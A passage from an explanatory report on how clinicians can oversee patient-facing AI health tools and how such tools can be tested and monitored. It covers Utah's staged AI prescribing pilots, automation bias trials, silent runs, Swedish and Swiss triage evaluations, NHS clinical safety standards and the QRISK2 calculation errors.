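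The arrangement depends on the visit taking place. Two of the 100 Boston patients missed theirs, and neither was harmed. All 100 had booked before using AMIE, but most people who find a questionnaire on an open web page have no appointment, so their clinician will never receive the transcript. A maker shouldn't describe a tool as clinician-reviewed unless the tool first checks that the user has booked a visit.

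### Loosening review in stages

A service may want close review at first and less later. Utah is trying this with AI that prescribes medicines. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment to new patients from a short list of skin products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, has a similar plan, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

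| Stage | Acne pilot | Renewal pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each decision in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | Weekly | Monthly |

The renewal pilot also has a pass mark for each stage. DevStyler reports that the AI must agree with the doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and in 99% of the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter version, in which the 250-case requirement applies to each class of drug and doctors later check about 10% of prescriptions at random.

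These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Suppose the acne AI makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 500. The chance of at least one such mistake is 18% in the first 100 patients and 63% in the first 500. The state has limited the possible damage mainly by restricting the AI to a few relatively safe products. A symptom checker that anyone can use for chest pain has no such protection, so its maker would need far more reviews before it could justify relaxing clinician oversight.

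Agreement with a doctor is also weaker evidence if the doctor sees the AI's decision first, because a tired reviewer who approves everything would produce 100% agreement. Ideally, the doctor would decide without seeing the AI's choice, at least in a random share of cases, and the service would compare the two decisions. The service should also count dangerous disagreements separately in the pass mark, because 98% agreement over 250 cases leaves five disagreements, which could be trivial or serious.

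### The reviews needed for 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 people without symptoms use the hypothetical tool from the first section, which has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and 5% of them have the condition. The tool flags 2,300 people, of whom 400 are ill and 1,900 are healthy. The other 7,700 include 100 people whose illness it missed. If each review takes five minutes, the work looks like this:

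| Whom clinicians review | Reviews | Hours | Missed cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 833 | 100 |
| Flagged people only | 2,300 | 192 | 0 |
| A random 5% of unflagged people | 385 | 32 | About 5 |

Live supervision of a 15-minute chat with every user would take 2,500 hours.

**Reviewing only the flagged people can't find any cases the tool missed.** It can also lower sensitivity, because a clinician may wrongly dismiss someone who is ill. If the reviewers correctly clear half of the 1,900 false alarms but also dismiss 20 of the 400 real cases, specificity rises from 80% to 90% and sensitivity falls from 80% to 76%. That may be a good trade if the follow-up test is invasive or scarce, but this is the wrong arrangement for a service that wants to protect people from false reassurance.

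The random sample that clinicians review includes about five of the roughly 100 missed cases. It is mainly useful for measuring how safe the tool is, which requires properly checking the sampled patients for the condition, not just rechecking their entries.

To find missed cases, a service should review the unflagged people most likely to be among them, such as those who skipped important questions or whose likely entry errors could move them across the cut-off. Suppose 770 of the 7,700 fit that description and they include 40 of the 100 missed cases. Reviewing them would take 64 hours, and clinicians would see one missed case for every 19 reviews, compared with one in 77 for the random sample. The 40 is an assumption, and a maker would have to find the real figure by checking both people who fit the description and people who don't.

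Users with symptoms need an examination whatever their score, so a clinician's time is better spent on seeing them than on reading their results.

### When the reviewer accepts a wrong result

Even when a review reaches the right person, it can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. A clinician may follow bad advice or overlook a problem that the machine did not flag.

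In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of people with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation of each prediction, which was an image highlighting what had influenced the model. The explanations hardly helped, and the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them.

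Training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomized 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from an LLM. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others.

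Both experiments used written cases and included far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Doctors who see an error in every second case may become suspicious, while a reviewer who has approved 200 correct results in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports the argument from a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. A patient-facing tool adds the user's errors as well. If a man understates his weight and the tool gives him a low risk score, the reviewer sees a moderate weight and a low score, which both seem reassuring but come from the same mistake.

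The usual reply is that clinicians and AI together can do better than either alone. The Swedish mammography trial is good evidence that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it did not test AI alone.

A person working with an AI does better than the AI alone only in some circumstances. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One trial with 50 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), shows the second pattern. Doctors who could use an LLM scored 76%, those with their usual resources scored 74%,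 and the LLM alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it.

A reviewer who has information the tool lacks can be useful without being better at reasoning. This will matter more as models improve, because fewer reviewers will be able to reason better than them from the same facts. The Boston clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE could do neither. Independent doctors rated the two sides' diagnoses and the safety of their plans about equally, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value. The clinicians could also read AMIE's transcript, so their opinions weren't independent of it.

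Clinicians reviewing a risk calculator's estimate can correct the user's entries if they can open the record, ring the user or arrange a blood pressure reading. If they have only the six entries used in the equation, they can add little and may make a sound estimate less accurate by adjusting it on a hunch.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The man in the earlier example weighs 95 kg and is 1.75 m tall, but he entered 93.3 kg and 1.775 m. The diabetes tool gives him a risk of 14.3%, just below the 15% cut-off. A reviewer who sees only "14.3%, no blood test" has no reason to question it, because a man who had measured himself accurately could get the same result. The error is in the entries, which the reviewer can't work out from the score.

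The reviewer could do much more with this display:

| Field | Entry | Source | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.775 m | From memory | A true height of 1.75 m gives a risk of 16.0%, so he should have a blood test |
| Weight | 93.3 kg | From memory | A true weight of 95 kg gives a risk of 15.4%, so he should have a blood test |
| Thirst, frequent urination, weight loss | None | User's answer | A yes would mean urgent medical advice |
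| Medicines | Missing | Skipped | A medicine that lowers blood sugar would mean that the tool is not for him |
| Predicted risk | 14.3% (could be 13.0% to 18.5%) | Calculated | Measuring his height would probably settle it |

The reviewer still can't tell that the height is wrong, but can see that nobody measured it and that a small error would change the advice. One text message asking the patient to check his height with a tape measure could settle it, and the missing medicines are a reason to contact him anyway.

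For a chatbot, the raw entries are the user's own words. Doctors who helped design the review screen for Vedadi and colleagues asked to see the transcript as well as the note. Relying on the note alone is risky because a model that misunderstands the user may repeat the mistake in the note it writes. If the user typed "my chest feels tight when I climb stairs" and the note says "breathless on exertion", a clinician can see the difference only by checking the transcript. Reading every transcript in full takes time, so the display could link each statement in the note to the transcript line it came from and list important questions the chatbot never asked.

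The model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need attention. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE became more confident as a chat went on, but that its confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. They also concluded that simply showing doctors the model's reasoning was unlikely to improve their diagnoses, which fits the small effect of explanations in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

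The order of the display may also matter, because a reviewer who sees the result at the top in large type may read everything below it as support. Showing the entries first and asking for a provisional decision before revealing the result would give the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with it. None of the trials described here tested this, and it would take longer, so a service might keep it for results near the cut-off and a random share of the rest.

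### Responsibility, time and authority to overrule

A service can put a clinician's name on a process without giving the clinician any real control. DevStyler reports that prescriptions from Utah's renewal pilot carry the name of a licensed physician. In the last stage, when doctors check only a sample, most prescriptions will reach the pharmacy without a doctor's review. Patients can then see from the name who is formally responsible, but not whether anyone reviewed the decision.

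The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) for the acne pilot runs for 12 months and states that it does not endorse the company's AI. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek any legal remedy that the agreement does not waive. A clinic that adopts a screening tool should settle the same points in writing before anyone uses it, including who is responsible for a wrong result that no clinician saw.

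Users need to know whether a clinician has reviewed their result. Someone who sees a health service's logo may well assume that one has, and will then be too reassured by a low-risk result. A plain statement such as "No clinician has looked at your answers" is more useful than a general disclaimer because it corrects that specific mistake. It should appear alongside the instruction on what to do.

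The service has to match reviewers' time to the number of users. If the 10,000 people use the tool over a month with 22 working days, about 105 flagged results will arrive each working day, which would take nearly nine hours to review at five minutes each. One clinician reviewing for two hours a day would fall behind by about 80 results a day. Reviewers under that pressure will probably skim, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. The service should decide in advance what to do when the queue is too long. It could book flagged people straight into an appointment or limit the number of new users. It shouldn't release unreviewed results while still telling people that a clinician checks them.

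Authority means that the reviewer's decision takes effect. In the system that Vedadi and colleagues tested, the doctor could rewrite the note and the message or replace the message with a consultation, and nothing reached the patient without the doctor's approval. In Boston, the supervising doctor could stop the chat. A reviewer who can only add a comment to a file lacks this authority, particularly if the user has already read the result and closed the page.

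A reviewer who overrules a result after the user has seen it needs a way to contact the user, permission to do so, and appointments or tests to offer. An anonymous web calculator provides none of these. Its maker can use later reviews to correct the tool, but can't help a woman whose breathlessness the tool didn't ask about. For a clinician to help her, the tool has to ask for contact details before it gives the result, and explain why. Some people will leave at that point, so the maker should still show them the emergency advice and where to get care.

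Clinicians should also be able to disagree with the tool as easily as they agree with it. If approval takes one click but an objection requires a written justification and a call to the software company, busy clinicians will object less often than they should. The service can check for this by adding a few cases with known errors to the queue, after telling reviewers that it will do so. A reviewer who approves these cases may be careless, but may also have had only 40 seconds per case or a screen that hid a missing entry, so the service should check the workload and display before blaming the clinician.

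## Testing the tool with real users and monitoring it after release

Adding known errors to a reviewer's queue tests only for mistakes somebody has already thought of. Real users make other mistakes, such as entering a relative's blood pressure or closing the page before the advice loads. Exam questions and simulated patients failed to predict how well real people would do with chatbots. The maker therefore has to test the tool with real users, and should start with tests in which a wrong result can't hurt anyone.

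### Five tests, from safest to riskiest

| Test | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on user-entered data | Does the tool still work when users supply the entries instead of nurses? | Whether people understand the result |
| Observation | Where do users misread, guess or give up? | How common each problem is |
| Silent run, with results recorded but not shown | Is the tool accurate for current users in the place where it will operate? | How people react to a result |
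| Supervised pilot | Do people get from the result to the right care, with staff ready to step in? | Rare harms, and whether usual care would have done better |
| Comparative trial | Do users fare better than people who take the usual route? | Very rare harms, and the effect of later changes |

The maker needs to watch only a few people use the tool. If a problem affects one user in ten, watching 5 people gives a 41% chance of seeing it, and watching 20 gives an 88% chance. The observers shouldn't help, because users will have nobody to help them at home.

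A silent run can reveal faults that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney has a blockage. Its C-statistic was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent run, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these changes, the C-statistic was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

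Silent runs are easier with hospital software because staff can carry on without seeing its output, whereas people who fill in a questionnaire at home expect an answer. The practical solution is to recruit people who already have an appointment and tell them they won't get a result. Someone still has to act at once if a participant reports chest pain.

### A silent test at a Swiss hospital

Meer reports a large test of this kind in *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*. At a hospital in Baden, 2,543 adults entered their own symptoms on a tablet before staff saw them. Neither the patients nor the doctors who later judged how urgent each case was saw the tool's advice.

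One doctor assessed each case and considered the tool's advice not urgent enough in 210 of them. Two more doctors agreed about 50 of the 210. Five others then judged whether the advice in those 50 cases had put the patient's life or health at risk. A majority thought it probably had in 4 cases, and all five thought so in none. The true rate of dangerous under-triage could plausibly be as high as 0.12% if all five doctors must agree, or 0.36% if a majority is enough. Both figures are below the 1% limit that the researchers had set in advance.

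The test has a serious weakness because the first three doctors read only the tool's summary of what the patient had entered. If a patient left out a sudden headache, the tool and the doctors would both have classed the case as mild, and it would have gone no further. Only the last five doctors saw hospital discharge reports, and only for the 50 cases. The result is good evidence that the tool gives safe advice on the facts entered, but weaker evidence that patients enter the right ones. Meer also heads the company that makes the tool, although independent researchers ran the trial and analysed the data.

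### Re-measuring a random subsample

To find out how inaccurate users' entries are, the service has to measure some users again. It should choose them at random after they submit the form, because people who expect a nurse to weigh them may fill it in more carefully. It should also include people the tool turned away, unlike the Australian prevention programme that measured only those who qualified.

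Suppose nurses measure 200 users of the diabetes questionnaire within a week and find that people understated their weight by 1.7 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 3 kg. With 200 people, the average is accurate to within about 0.4 kg. Using the nurses' measurements changes the advice for 20 people, or 10%, and the true share is probably between 6% and 15%. The service should report separately how many of the 20 had wrongly missed out on a blood test.

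A service can learn more by measuring extra people near the cut-off, but it then has to weight the results by group size. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 users are near the cut-off, and nurses measure 100 of them and 100 of the other 9,000. The advice changes for 30 of the 100 people near the cut-off and 1 of the 100 others. Adding these up gives 31 in 200, or 15.5%. The correct estimate for all users is 3.9% (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%), because only a tenth of them are near the cut-off.

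To check a chatbot, a clinician can phone a random sample of users on the same day and take the history again without reading the chat. Any important fact that comes up only in the call is a possible omission from the chat. Some differences will not be errors, because symptoms change and the chatbot's questions may have helped the user remember more.

### What following up 300 people can show

Re-measurement can't show whether a low-risk result was right. To avoid verification bias, the service also has to test for the condition in some of the people the tool didn't flag.

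Suppose testing finds no cases in a random sample of 300 unflagged people. If 1% of all unflagged people were ill, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a true rate of 1% is still just plausible. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* people contains no cases, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

In the earlier example of 10,000 users without symptoms, the tool left 7,700 people unflagged. If 1% of them were missed cases, that would be 77 people. Following up 300 unflagged people and finding no missed cases is weak evidence, because the true rate could still be about 1%.

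A larger sample gives a usable estimate of sensitivity. Suppose the service tests all 2,300 flagged people and finds 400 cases. If it also tests a random 770 of the unflagged people, or one in ten, and finds 10 cases, it can estimate that the tool missed 100. Sensitivity is then 400 out of 500, or 80%. By chance, the 10 cases could have been 5 or 18, so the true sensitivity is probably between 69% and 89%.

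These calculations assume that everyone in the sample takes part. Someone in hospital can't answer the phone, so the service should look up the records of people it fails to reach. The test also has to match the prediction. A blood test can show whether someone has diabetes now, but not whether a ten-year risk estimate was right.

### Rare harms and comparative trials

A dangerous delay that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not show up in any of these samples. To rule out a rate that high, evaluators would have to follow up about 30,000 people and find no cases, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes a call. The only realistic way to cover so many people is to link the tool's log to hospital, laboratory and death records, which requires users' identities and a legal basis for using their records.

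Even linked records don't show what would have happened without the tool. Estimating that requires a trial that randomly assigns people to the tool or the usual route and uses the same records to count visits, diagnoses and harm in both groups. The trial should include people who abandon the questionnaire, since they may be the ones the tool failed.

The trial should measure time to diagnosis from the day each person is assigned to a group. If a woman uses the tool on 1 March, gets a reassuring result, sees her GP on 1 June and receives a diagnosis on 8 June, counting from the GP visit would record only 7 of the 99 days she waited.

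Trials of this kind are scarce. Region Örebro län's *Digital triagering i primärvården* (2023) found no study, among 316 search results, that compared digital triage with nurses' telephone triage in real primary care patients. SBU, Sweden's health technology agency, lists the question as an evidence gap in *Automated digital triage in primary care*.

Veeva's *Digital versus telephone symptom assessment and triage in primary care* lists a Swedish feasibility trial, with a planned 120 patients, examining whether people go to the level of care they were advised to use. The trial is far too small to compare harm between digital and telephone triage. If serious harm affected 1 in 1,000 people in one group and 2 in 1,000 in the other, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Umeå University's *Evaluation of 1177 direkt for online assessment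 of health problems*, a doctoral project that began in January 2026, compares how much care people need after a digital assessment with how much they need after a nurse's.

### What the reporting and safety standards ask for

Researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting these tests. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has 27 items and covers prediction models that use either regression or machine learning. It replaces the 2015 checklist. For a patient-facing tool, the most informative items are probably those on how the researchers measured each input and handled missing values.

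DECIDE-AI is a reporting checklist for early tests in live care, such as a supervised pilot. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its 17 AI-specific and 10 general items. Researchers who follow them describe the intended patients and users, current practice and where the tool fits into care, and consider reporting safety outcomes and human factors. For a full trial, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the report, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*. None of these checklists sets a pass mark, so a report can cover every item and still describe an unsafe tool.

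England also has two standards for managing clinical risk. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the care organisations that use them. Makers have to manage clinical risks proportionately, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the evidence for DCB0129 is a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. One entry in the log might be "User leaves blood pressure blank, tool substitutes an average, and a woman with high blood pressure gets a low risk." The maker would record beside it how the tool prevents this and the evidence that the safeguard works.

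A silent run can supply some of that evidence. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team ran its software without showing radiologists the output, then used the findings to prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and health and care providers must "have regard" to them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers. Its focus groups identified AI and monitoring after release as needing strengthening. The public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

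Many organisations don't follow existing safety standards. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports on a survey of NHS organisations that used a total of 14,848 digital technologies. Only 17% had full safety assurance, and 70% had no documented assurance. A clinic that wants to adopt a tool should therefore ask to see its hazard log, even if other NHS organisations already use it.

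### How a Swedish region found faults in its triage service

Region Gävleborg's *Utvärdering av medicinsk vårdkvalité i tjänsten Min vård Gävleborg* (2023) covers the first three months of a digital triage service launched in May 2022. The service handled 13,573 cases. In 76% of them, a nurse on the telephone advice line entered the answers for the patient.

A team reviewed complaints and incident reports every day and gave each a colour. Red meant stopping the platform, and orange meant correcting the fault within 72 hours. The team found no red cases and two orange ones. In one, the questions about blood clots could have delayed treatment for a patient with a clot in a vein near the armpit. The team changed the questions within 24 hours, and the patient was treated without complications. In the other, a wrongly linked form sent a patient for a test without assigning anyone to deal with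 the result.

The region also searched for harm that nobody had reported. Its IT department listed the adults who had an unplanned health care visit within 72 hours of using the service, and reviewers read all 357 records. They found harm or a risk of harm in 79 cases, and the triage software had caused or contributed to 47 of these. Most of the 47 involved delays, such as a wait of up to eight hours with urinary symptoms. The reviewers considered these delays medically harmless, though they prolonged the patients' discomfort.

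The region presents the 47 cases as 0.35% of the total, which is probably too low. The reviewers did not look at children, planned visits or the most urgent third of cases, and a missed cancer would rarely lead to an unplanned visit within three days. The rate also varied by type of advice. Self-care advice made up 8% of all cases but 34% of the 47, or roughly one harm or risk of harm for every 70 people advised to look after themselves.

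Only about 14 of the 357 records belonged to people who had used the service without a nurse. The reviewers found no harm in these records, but with so few of them, the true rate of harm could be almost one in five. Region Gävleborg draws no conclusion about people who use the service on their own.

The record review also showed the limits of relying on complaints. Of the 79 cases, 32 were unrelated to the software, and several of these were serious. Staff had not reported some of them, and the departments concerned didn't know about them. In England, the safety investigator HSSIB found that harm linked to GPs' online consultation tools is also under-reported, according to Digital Health's *Patient harm linked to GP tech is ‘underreported’, says report*.

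### A council's appraisal of digital health checks

In *Digital Health Checks in Westmorland and Furness*, Beckett (2026) assessed whether a council in north-west England should offer digital NHS Health Checks alongside the usual ones. Beckett, a public health manager at the council, drew partly on a pilot of 1,569 digital checks, nearly all in workplaces. Of the participants aged 40 or over, 68% had never had an NHS Health Check. Fewer than 10% of all participants needed a GP referral (13.5% of men and 2.5% of women).

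The low referral rate is good for GPs' workload, but it is weak evidence that the check is safe. Most of the workers may have been healthy, or the check may have missed people who needed referral, and the pilot's results don't include later diagnoses among workers who were not referred.

This gap also affects the economic case. Beckett estimates that, for every 10,000 eligible people, digital checks would produce 40 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health) and face-to-face checks 20. Digital checks would cost £150,840 more, or £7,542 for each additional quality-adjusted life year, which is well within the usual NHS limit. These figures imply 4,000 completed digital checks and 2,500 face-to-face ones, with each digital check doing slightly more good. If a digital check did only half as much good as Beckett assumes, the digital option, which the council prefers, would cost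 more for the same benefit.

Beckett acknowledges that the model rests on assumptions and recommends keeping face-to-face checks and repeating the evaluation after 12 months with local data. The appraisal also needs to reconcile the number of studies in its evidence review, which is 18 in the main text and 12 in the appendix. Its proposed dashboard tracks measures including uptake by demographic group, referrals, follow-up times, satisfaction and cost. The council should add diagnoses among people the check did not refer.

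### What to monitor, and when to pause

The triggers in this table are examples. A service should set its own before release, because afterwards people may have a reason to explain away a month of poor results.

| What to monitor | Sample trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing and implausible entries | The share for any field rises by half in a week | Check the form and any recent update within one working day |
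| Results by age, language and access to care | One group's completion or flagging rate is well outside the expected range for two months | Observe users from that group and offer them another route |
| Flagged people who have not seen a clinician | More than 10% after four weeks, or anyone with an urgent result after one day | Ring them, and stop inviting new users until staff catch up |
| Later diagnoses among unflagged people | 20 in a month when the service expected 10 | Stop giving low-risk results and review every case |
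| Complaints and incident reports | One credible report of serious harm | Pause the affected part the same day |
| Changes to the model | One newly missed emergency in a fixed set of test cases | Restore the previous version or pause the tool |

Triggers have to allow for chance. If 500 people use the tool each week and 10% leave their blood pressure blank, the weekly count will usually be between 37 and 63. A count of 60 is within that range, but a count of 75 almost certainly has a specific cause, such as a new phone layout that hides the field. The service will need to combine several months of results for a language that only 20 people use each week.

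A tool can lose much of its benefit when people it flags never see a clinician. If a fifth of the 400 ill people flagged in the earlier example never have the follow-up test, the service loses 80 cases on top of the 100 that the tool missed. It finds 320 of the 500 people with the condition, or 64%. In Gävleborg, 5.2% of cases passed their time limit before any clinic picked them up. The system then showed each case to more clinics and, as a last resort, to the telephone nurses or an on-call team.

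Because records miss more diagnoses among people with poor access to care, the service should also contact a random sample of them directly.

A maker should rerun the fixed test cases after every update, and also on a schedule, because an LLM's supplier may change the model between the maker's updates. The cases should cover every route by which data enter the tool, since a fault may affect only one of them. This happened with QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator in SystmOne, a record system for British GPs made by the company TPP. The MHRA explained that errors in matching the record's codes to the calculator's inputs made some risks too high and others too low. According to Pulse's *QRISK2 Incident*, scores may have been wrong since 2009, but TPP identified the errors only in April 2016. The errors affected scores calculated from data that the system filled in from the record, but not those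 for which a doctor cleared the form and typed everything in, so tests using only typed entries would have missed them.

TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The MHRA considered the overall risk to them low.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found little evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire clinical AI in practice. At a minimum, a named person should have the authority to pause the tool at any hour, without first having to prove that it caused harm. While it is paused, the page should still list emergency symptoms and ways to reach a clinician.

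The service also has to find the people who have already received a wrong result. It can do so only if it has stored each user's entries, result, software version and contact details.
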